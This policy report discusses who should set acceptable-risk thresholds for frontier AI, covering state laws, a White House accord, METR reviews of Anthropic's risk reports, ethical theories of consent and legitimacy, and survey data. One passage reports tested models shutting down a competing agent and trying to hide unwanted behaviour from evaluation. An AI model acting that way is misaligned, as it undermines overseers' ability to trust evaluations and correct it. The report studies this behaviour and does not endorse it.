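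California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law's figures for deaths and damage determine which harms a framework must address, but they do not prohibit a developer from accepting a risk of causing those harms.

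New York came closer to setting a public standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Unreasonable" had no precise definition, but courts could have interpreted it, as they do in negligence cases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in 2027.

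Suppose one developer's framework accepts up to 5 extra expected deaths a year and another's accepts only 1. In California, the first developer could release the invented model from earlier in the report, which adds 2 expected deaths a year, and still comply with its framework. The second would break the law by releasing the same model. Such laws therefore give companies a reason to write loose or vague limits. Publication partly counters this, because journalists, researchers and customers can see which company has the weaker rules.

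GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This helps explain why all three focus on making companies state and follow a process. Legislators turned an existing voluntary practice into a legal duty but left the hardest choice, how much risk is acceptable, to the companies. The federal Executive Order 14409 does include a government-set threshold, but it covers only models' cyber capabilities, and officials keep its details secret.

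### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes the two-page agreement as having four layers of controls and audits.

At the bottom layer, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems or gains unintended access. Above this, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator then makes an independent assessment. At the top, an independent committee of the board receives reports from every layer below and makes sure the company acts on them.

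The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on a timetable, CNA reported. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" for the board committee to meet and review compliance. This means companies may hire auditors a month before finishing the standards the auditors will check.

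The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord's flexibility, partly because companies can choose an auditor that doesn't need a government license. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public promise. But it asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", what penalties a company might face, and what would happen if a new frontier developer refused to sign.

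A more basic gap is that the accord covers how companies check their controls but doesn't set a level of risk the controls should achieve. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring detects 90% of attempted sabotage, as the company intended, but would have no official standard for judging whether 90% is enough. The accord does give the board committee information it might not otherwise have received, which would also be useful if a regulator later set a limit.

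### An outside check on Anthropic's risk report

Two reviews from late 2026 give some idea of how well a company can judge its own risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote both about Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The change followed worrying behaviour in tests that Anthropic had designed to bring it out. In one experiment, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a competitor. It also tried to hide some of its unwanted behaviour from evaluation.

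Anthropic still considered catastrophic harm unlikely. It argued that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably prevent the worst results of milder problems. It also listed the main ways it could be wrong, including that models might detect tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They put much less weight on its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of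 risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

So Anthropic probably gave the right answer, but for reasons that won't last. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, each improvement weakens the case for its safety, and METR doubted that Anthropic would notice when that case failed. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions.

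### How Anthropic declared its own threshold met

The other review concerned the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

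The policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, a ninefold increase in what Anthropic calls effective scale. At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the work doesn't always double the progress.

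In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

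On the same day, METR published a wider investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the range of uncertainty was about 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide for anyone to use the difference between 1.97 and 2 to decide whether Anthropic has crossed a line. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that it already had.

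In documents it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had now met the threshold. It was judging by the general pace of its research and the models it expected to build, not by anything its existing models had done. On 9 November, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner notes that these statements are compatible, because the assessment concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

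A company has good reason to act on expected progress, because test results arrive after the research that produced them and waiting for proof may mean responding too late. Anthropic admitted in the 2 November filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. But expectations are much harder for outsiders to check than test results. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or when it expected them. It also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, but the redactions leave the public unable to assess the forecast.

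Anthropic also wrote the threshold and had changed it twice that year. A revision on 8 July made clear that the company would not count AI as dramatically accelerating progress if the overall pace was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The revision came a week before the date on which the August report assessed the company's models. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had proved difficult to define. The explanation is reasonable, and there is no sign that the company made the change to avoid crossing the threshold, but a nuclear operator cannot redefine an acceptable accident rate a week before an inspection.

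Passing the threshold does not automatically stop anything. At this stage, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for signs of danger. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also said it did not expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

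### The companies' case for setting the limits themselves

The companies argue that they know the most about their models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that most details about the technology and its risks have come from AI companies. The companies see models before anyone else, can run expensive tests and employ many of the people who understand the results. A regulator without this information could easily forbid something harmless or miss something dangerous.

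But companies' advantage in knowledge mostly supports letting them estimate the risk, not decide how much is acceptable. That advantage also depends partly on who has access to internal information. METR found problems in Anthropic's report once it could read the unredacted version, and its wider investigation used internal data and staff interviews.

Speed is a better argument, because Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and a legislature could not have kept up. Some of these changes corrected problems. In May, for example, the company revised its threshold for new biological weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. It has also found that fixed lists of safeguards become too rigid as models and attacks change.

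Because of this flexibility, outsiders cannot rely on the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so everything depends on trust. Anthropic has revised both the safeguards and the definitions of the thresholds, whereas a nuclear operator can change its safeguards but not the limit they must meet.

The companies also point out that someone has to set limits while the law does not. Anthropic blamed the February changes partly on the lack of federal agreement about regulation. It argues that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, and whether it is right depends on how much influence a company at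 the frontier has and how much its progress pushes rivals to hurry.

Amodei defended the strategy in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, which thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows it can build AI responsibly and so raises standards across the industry. As evidence that Anthropic makes real sacrifices, he cites its strict filters on biological questions, which also block some legitimate scientists and send customers to competitors. He also says Anthropic had models as capable as Mythos in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against their use for hacking.

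These examples are good evidence that a company can choose safety over revenue without a law forcing it to, but weaker evidence that it will keep doing so when the cost is much higher, or that its competitors will do the same. Amodei has called for the government to have the power to block releases. Anthropic's policy also recommends that third parties ultimately decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

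## What could give anyone the right to accept this risk on behalf of others?

A company can estimate a risk correctly and still have no right to impose it on strangers. Legitimacy is what gives a decision-maker the right, and not just the power, to decide for others, and philosophers disagree about where it comes from. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies the power that computing systems give some people over others, asks what people use their power for, how they use it and whether they are the right people to hold it. A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others, so a company might save thousands of lives by releasing a model and still be the wrong body to have made that choice.

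Lazar also argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that the powerful owe members of a community an explanation, because members must be able to tell whether the powerful are acting legitimately. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence make this kind of check harder.

### Consent and the veto problem

The simplest argument against imposing AI risk is that people have a right not to be endangered without their agreement. Releasing a powerful model puts nearly everyone in some danger, and almost none of them have agreed to it. On this argument, the release wrongs them even if no attack ever happens.

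The first premise would also forbid much of ordinary life, because people could veto one another's activities. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that a rule of actual consent would let you veto anyone else's driving in your town, because each driver slightly raises your chance of dying. The drivers could veto your coal fire in return, since its smoke harms their health.

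People's right not to be put at risk might lapse when the probability of harm is tiny, but Hansson, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, doubts that a theory of rights can set the threshold. A theory that counts stealing a penny as a violation sets no minimum size for a harm that is certain, so it has no principled way to set a minimum probability either. Asking what people would agree to under fair conditions doesn't solve the problem, because some reasonable people try to avoid the worst outcome while others go by the average.

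Hansson keeps the right not to be exposed to risk but allows other considerations to override it. Cost-benefit analysis would let a factory pollute its neighbourhood as long as the rest of the country gained enough. Requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it is too strict, since a stranger's driving does nothing for you. Traffic is acceptable because you may drive too, and the arrangement as a whole leaves you better off. People can also exchange different risks, as when two towns each accept a factory that makes something the other town uses.

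The last condition is fairness. A society could give all its dangerous jobs to one class and still leave that class slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore proposes that a person should be exposed to a risk only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

AI passes this test less easily than driving does, because most pedestrians can also drive, but only a handful of companies can release a frontier model. So the justification has to come from a wider exchange, in which people accept some danger from AI and get medicines, cheaper services or better protection in return.

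If the invented model's 2 expected victims a year were drawn at random from 8 billion people, each person's extra annual risk would be 1 in 4 billion, and almost any benefit would outweigh it. But a farmer whose country can't afford the new medicines may get no benefit, so even this tiny risk could violate the rule. A developer that spread the benefits more widely would have a better case for imposing the same risk. Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it leaves open who should judge whether a system is equitable.

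### Judging a risk by the chances or by the outcome

Contractualism, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers another way to respect individuals. Under this theory, an act is right if it can be justified to every person, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Each person's complaint is considered separately, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death.

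Contractualists disagree about how to count a complaint about a risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates the dispute with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless officials choose one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die.

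On the *ex ante* view, officials should compare each child's prospects before vaccination. If a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's expected value is 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 with Vaccine 2. Officials should therefore choose Vaccine 2, and they can truthfully tell the parents of a child who died that they acted in that child's interest. On the *ex post* view, officials should compare how the children end up. Some children will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so officials should choose Vaccine 1.

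Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and forces a bystander to choose where the villain shoots. One box is ordinary glass, and a shot at it will kill the person inside. The other 25 are heavy glass, and shots at them will scar the hostages inside, lowering each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see who is in the ordinary box, both views favour saving that person.

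If the boxes are opaque instead, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view now favours letting one hostage die to spare the other 25 some scars. Rüger sees no reason why the opaque glass should matter.

AI developers are usually in the position of the bystander with opaque boxes. Nobody knows who would die in an attack, so each person's risk looks negligible and the ex ante view permits almost any model with widespread benefits. Suppose officials learned that the likely attackers would target one city of a million people. The expected toll would still be 2 deaths a year, but each resident's extra risk would be 1 in 500,000, which would make their complaint 8,000 times as strong as before.

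The ex post view has the opposite problem, because it would forbid driving for pleasure. If enough people do it, some of them will almost certainly kill someone, and no driver's enjoyment outweighs a death. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen finds both views unsatisfactory and proposes counting the harms people suffer as well as the risks they live under. The philosopher Francis would also give more weight to the number of people affected, so that a small risk of serious harm to very many people can sometimes outweigh certain harm to a few.

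An extinction risk is harder to dismiss on any of these views. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is right, every living person would have a large complaint, even without adding the complaints together.

### The harm of waiting

Refusing or delaying a model's release can also lead to deaths. In the invented example, three more months of work on safeguards would prevent one expected death a year but delay research that saves 50 lives a year. The delay would lead to 12.5 deaths, and the safeguards would take 12.5 years to prevent as many, far longer than developers usually keep a model in service. On these numbers, a careful regulator should allow the release.

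Defenders of delay can reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Hansson's right protects people from risks created by other people's actions, and a regulator that makes a company wait doesn't give anyone cancer. But the regulator is stopping someone else from helping, so it isn't quite a bystander. The distinction is a reason to demand more from those who impose risks, but the regulator must still take the patients into account.

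The ex ante view can even give one patient too much weight. Suppose a woman will certainly die this year without a cure that only a new AI system can find, and the system also has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the developer goes ahead, her chance of survival rises from zero to 90%, while everyone else's falls from 100% to 90%. Comparing only the strongest individual complaints would favor her over 8 billion people. This is a good reason to consider how many people are affected, as Francis does.

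The case for delay is much stronger when the possible harm is extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is extremely optimistic. Delaying it for a year would then allow 30 million deaths. But the delay would prevent as many expected deaths if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points, counting only people alive today. If the risk were 10%, a year of safety work that removed a twentieth of it would more than make up for the delay.

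Releasing a powerful model and delaying it can both lead to deaths, so blocking a release requires authority just as allowing one does. Patients waiting for a cure have a strong claim to be heard in that decision, but the company that hopes to sell them the cure can't treat their claim as its own.

### Who should have a say?

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate this with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, bringing milder weather to some countries and worse storms to others. American law may allow the project, but under the principle people in those countries should have a say too. The same reasoning applies when a company in California releases a model that could help someone start an epidemic anywhere.

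The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a broad version of the principle in 2007. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) restates it to include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. It covers all possible decisions because nobody can know whom a vote will affect until they know which options are available and which one wins. Under this version, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Goodin accepts that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people care so little about strangers.

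Critics see this as a reason to reject the principle. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who supported it, was troubled by a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should vote in US elections. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it can't draw boundaries between electorates, which is what people wanted the principle for. If having a say depends on having interests at stake, it's also unclear why people with very different stakes should get equal votes.

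Bowman (2022) explains in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* that the main rival rule gives a say only to people who are subject to a decision, such as those who must obey a law. This works well enough for income tax. But releasing a model imposes no legal duty on a family in Kenya, so the family would have no say even if the model helped start an epidemic that killed them.

Fung and Gray's idea of influence includes forms weaker than a vote, such as a right to speak at a hearing or a duty on decision-makers to examine how their choices affect outsiders. A government could impose that duty on AI companies without a world parliament.

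Future people can't vote or speak at a hearing. Parents can look after their children's interests, but Goodin doubts that this works over centuries. If each generation takes 30 years and everyone has two children, a person alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the generation born 300 years from now. (Goodin gives 256, an arithmetical slip.) Nobody can know what so many distant strangers will want, or care about each of them as a parent would. He therefore wants laws that limit what today's majorities may do to future generations, perhaps with a public commissioner to enforce them.

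This argument fits extinction poorly, because extinction would leave no future people to have interests. It works better for harms that later generations would live with, such as a permanent dictatorship. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö goes further and denies that we can affect people several generations away, which would remove their claim to a say. Someone who thinks extinction is especially terrible because of the lives it would prevent needs a different theory to justify that view.

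### Should the people who know most decide?

The case for rule by experts also has two plausible premises: some decisions about AI are better than others, and some people are better at recognizing the better ones. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts both but denies that those people should therefore rule, an inference he calls the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

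Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another source of authority. He argues that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, a category that excludes crazy and vicious views but includes many mistaken ones. For example, he writes in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) that even if Catholics were right about what the law should be, other people could reasonably doubt it, so being right would not entitle Catholics to rule.

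He also worries that educated people may share some trait that distorts their moral judgement and that nobody has thought to check for. One such trait is easy to find among AI experts, since many of those who know most about frontier models chose to build them and own shares in the companies that sell them. An outsider can believe these experts are honest and still doubt they weigh the risks as other people would.

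But fairness alone doesn't justify democracy either. If it did, Estlund argues, a government could save the cost of elections by flipping a coin. He compares democracy to a jury trial. People should usually respect a verdict even if it is wrong, because trials tend to reach the right answer and people with very different views can see that they do. Similarly, democracy has to make better decisions than chance would, and better than any other method acceptable to all qualified points of view, but it doesn't have to outperform experts.

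The economist Bryan Caplan was not persuaded, and replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason for holding power than "because there are more of us". Caplan's post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes a related argument by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who would deny the vote to uninformed and irrational people. Brennan's argument is based on the harm such voters do to others, so it doesn't need to assume that experts have earned the right to rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy* also concludes that the objection doesn't block every form of rule by the well informed.

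*Authority and Expertise* offers a reply that doesn't depend on what people find acceptable. An expert's authority is useful because it makes up for other people's unreliable judgement, so it isn't useful if their judgement about whether to defer to the expert is about as unreliable. This applies well to AI, because a legislator who can't tell whether Anthropic's risk report is sound will find it almost as hard to tell whether to trust Anthropic or its critics.

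Caplan's point is strongest for factual questions. It is much weaker for choosing an acceptable level of risk, because it isn't clear what would make someone an expert on that.

### Leaving the thresholds to the public

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that technologists should quantify risks and leave the thresholds to democratic deliberation. They take this division of labour from Chauncey Starr, who thought a technologist's role in a democracy ended with measuring the risk. He saw putting technical experts in charge of the decision as a sign of autocracy. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, similarly limits experts to investigating facts and options.

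Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of taking over the public's role in deciding how much risk is acceptable. They say these groups use a supposed arms race with China and speculation about existential risk to justify weak safety standards, especially for military AI. The criticism fits some arguments for building AI faster. But a belief in existential risk can just as easily support stricter limits, and a democratic debate about thresholds would have to consider that belief.

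They also overstate how democratically older industries were regulated when they write that the United States set most of its safety thresholds through broad democratic deliberation. Many regulators simply copied limits from elsewhere. Even so, an elected legislature can overrule a regulator that copies a bad number, whereas it has no such control over a company's voluntary policy.

Separating measurement from judgement is hard. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that tests of a model's capabilities can contain hidden decisions about how much risk to tolerate. An engineer who chooses the pass mark for a biology test makes such a decision, perhaps without noticing. The amount of evidence people should demand also depends on the stakes. Hansson asks you to imagine that you have checked that a revolver is empty, and someone then asks to point it at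 your head and pull the trigger. You could sensibly refuse. The public therefore needs a say in how cautious the estimates should be, as well as in the final limit.

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that these calls don't answer a real need for legitimacy, that they duplicate existing institutions, and that broad participation uses resources in ways that create injustice. He adds that public participation can be morally short-sighted and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather democratize the agencies that already carry out public decisions.

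In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) respond to eight common sceptical arguments. They concede that democratising AI may have drawbacks but think critics have dismissed it too early. In a talk published by Publix, Zimmermann also warns against treating corporate decisions about AI as purely technical. Part of the dispute is over what "democratising AI" means. Companies sometimes use it to mean giving more people access, but New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* objects that democracy requires a fair way of making collective decisions, which a free chatbot doesn't provide.

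Himmelreich's objections are convincing against a public vote on every new model, because developers release models too often and few voters would have time to study the evidence. The claim that existing institutions already do the job is much less convincing for risk thresholds, because current laws mostly let companies choose their own. His alternative doesn't support leaving that choice to companies. A legislature could set the thresholds after a public debate and have an agency apply them, without any new form of mass participation.

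### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Best argument for its right to decide | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Company | It knows its model best and can act quickly | The people at risk can't remove its leaders and can reasonably doubt their judgement |
| Elected government | Citizens can debate the limit and vote out the people who set it | Foreigners and future people have no vote |
| Security agency | It has secret intelligence about attackers, and an elected government can delegate the decision to it | Citizens can't check reasoning that they can't see |
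| International body | It can represent people in many of the countries at risk | Some member governments don't answer to their own people |
| Citizens' assembly (a group of residents chosen by lottery) | Its members can study the evidence and have no product to sell | Nobody elected them, and they may have no power to enforce a decision |

A security agency has a better claim to estimate the risk of an attack than to decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Starr thought military organisations put too much weight on protecting the state and too little on harm to individuals. Secrecy also conflicts with Lazar's demand for an explanation. A government can reduce that conflict by publishing the level of risk it accepts and keeping only the test details secret.

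The all-affected principle favours an international body over any single government, but a country's membership in that body doesn't guarantee its people a say. Goodin argues that a people that hands power to a larger body still governs itself only if that body responds to its wishes. A council of governments that includes dictatorships would give many of the people at risk no more influence than before.

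A citizens' assembly resembles Estlund's jury, but choosing its members by lottery doesn't give it authority unless its process tends to produce good decisions. A jury also has authority because the legal system gives it a defined job. If a company organises an assembly but can ignore its decision, the assembly is only giving advice.

The theories disagree most sharply about an elected government that accepts a risk after an open debate and turns out to be wrong. Suppose it approves the hypothetical model, and an attacker uses it to kill 1,000 people, most of them abroad. Estlund would say the decision may still have had authority over the government's own citizens, just as a mistaken verdict can. Under the all-affected principle, the foreign victims should have had a say before the release. Hansson would ask whether they had received a fair share of the benefits. If they had received none,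 he would say the government wronged them even before the attack.

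## What do experts and the public say when they are asked?

Few researchers have asked experts or the public what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept, but many more have asked who should decide. Experts tend to favour a panel drawn from several groups. Americans prefer the government to AI companies when pollsters offer only those two options, but the preference weakens when people can choose something else or say they don't know.

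### The experts' preference for a mixed panel

Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed experts in September and October 2024 on how to set limits on AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the results as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The team invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers outside it, and 166 of these 379 took part. They rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). About 127 answered the question about who should set thresholds.

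| "Thresholds should be set..." | Average rating |
|---|---|
| by stakeholder panels (for example, governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people) | +1.08 |
| by governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| solely by governments | −0.42 |
| solely by AI companies for now, but eventually by governments | −1.03 |
| solely by AI companies | −1.43 |

The experts gave their lowest rating to an option close to the current arrangement, in which companies mostly choose their own limits. Their other answers suggest why. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (+1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (+1.44). They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a model had crossed a threshold (+1.56) and governments to be able to enforce the consequences (+1.46).

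A stakeholder panel is easy to support because the phrase leaves open the difficult choices of who sits on it, how members vote and what happens when the companies and the affected people disagree. Schuett and colleagues list a process for creating such panels as a task for future research.

Who sits on a panel also affects what it counts as a risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Berkeley researchers that also recommends setting thresholds through deliberation among several groups, covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities in its first draft. After a workshop and written feedback, the researchers added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption.

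The experts were less keen on input from the public than on input from other experts. They rated input from academic and research institutions at +1.43, from AI companies at +1.12 and from the public at +0.66. Some worried that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

They gave almost equal support to three ways of choosing an acceptable level of risk: expert opinion (+0.63), limits from other industries (+0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (+0.59). They did not support Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from everyday behaviour (−0.02). The questionnaire did not include the option of asking the public what risk they would accept.

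Experts also split over whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be barred from release. The statement opposing such a rule received an average rating of 0.00. Opinions varied most on whether to define some thresholds by training compute. The roughly 25 private-sector respondents leaned against using compute to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (+0.79). Private-sector respondents also opposed separate thresholds for open-weight models, which the others supported. The groups are small, so the exact gaps are unreliable.

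The survey's authors acknowledge a more basic weakness. They never asked whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and their 98 statements about how to design thresholds may have suggested to respondents that they are. Schuett had also co-written Koessler and colleagues' paper arguing for risk thresholds.

Alongside the survey, the OECD held a public consultation on its website from 26 July to 1 October 2024. Anyone could log in and answer six open questions, but only 45 people did. They included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and people whose papers other participants recommended, so the consultation mostly added more experts. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation.

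### What the figure of 51% to 78% means

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce risk. One was "intolerable risk thresholds", which would require a company to halt development and deployment as soon as a model crossed limits set by a third party, such as a regulator or standards body. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that these thresholds would effectively reduce risk.

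Agreement ranged from 51% to 78% because the experts answered separately for four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors such as power or digital networks, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and other serious threats to public health, and harmful discrimination.

Uuk and colleagues asked experts to assume that having third parties set the thresholds was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. An expert could agree that the measure would work under those conditions and still oppose it as too expensive, or doubt that a competent regulator exists, so the figure doesn't show how many wanted it. Uuk and colleagues warn against reading agreement as endorsement. They did not ask about thresholds set by companies, so the answers can't show that experts think third parties would do better.

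Only a quarter of the 303 people approached completed the survey, and 8% of respondents worked in industry. The experts were more confident in some other measures. Between 62% and 87% thought independent audits before release would reduce risk, and between 70% and 91% thought the same of reporting safety incidents. Both measures could provide evidence for whoever sets the limit, but they leave open who that should be.

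### Whom the public would put in charge

Three American surveys asked more directly about who should be in charge. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from 10 and 11 June 2026. They came from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults a week later for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It recruited some of them by random sampling. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle's *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026) uses a nationally representative survey of 2,000 adults that the research organisation RAND ran in March and April 2025.

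| Survey | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Whether the government or companies should lead on safety standards | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |
| Verasight | Who should generally have the final say when the two disagree over safety | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Verasight | Whom people trust more to determine whether a model is safe | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |
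| Sargent and colleagues | Whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI | "None of the above" came first, followed by partnerships |

In the first three rows, at least twice as many people chose the government as chose companies. This is fairly good evidence that Americans don't want companies to make the final decisions, but weaker evidence that they want the government to make them, because the government was the only alternative offered. The government also lost its majority when more people said they were unsure or unfamiliar with the issue.

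RAND's respondents had more options, including a public-private partnership and a multinational one. More than half of those who chose an institution picked one of these two, which resembles the experts' preference for a mixed panel. Most respondents had also said that American leadership in AI was important, so apparently many saw no contradiction between national leadership and shared control.

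But "manage and operate" suggests running the models rather than setting limits on them. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, although some people may have considered every option and distrusted them all.

Trust in the government can also depend on who is running it. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Someone who supports government control in principle may therefore oppose it under a particular president. A Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025 found that 8 in 10 favoured developing AI carefully, but voters agreed much less about who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

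### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute also asked voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%.

The same people answered both questions, and their answers are consistent. Many preferred safety rules to a ban, and a ban to no action. But a campaigner could cite one result to claim that most voters support a ban, and an AI company could cite the other to claim that most oppose it.

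Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% on the poll's other questions. The lowest figure came from a question about government experts testing models for national security risks. That question included the objection that testing could give the government too much influence and slow down American AI. The highest figure came from a choice between "no regulation" and "regulatory guardrails", which the pollsters described as preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons. Few people will choose "no regulation" when the alternative is described that way.

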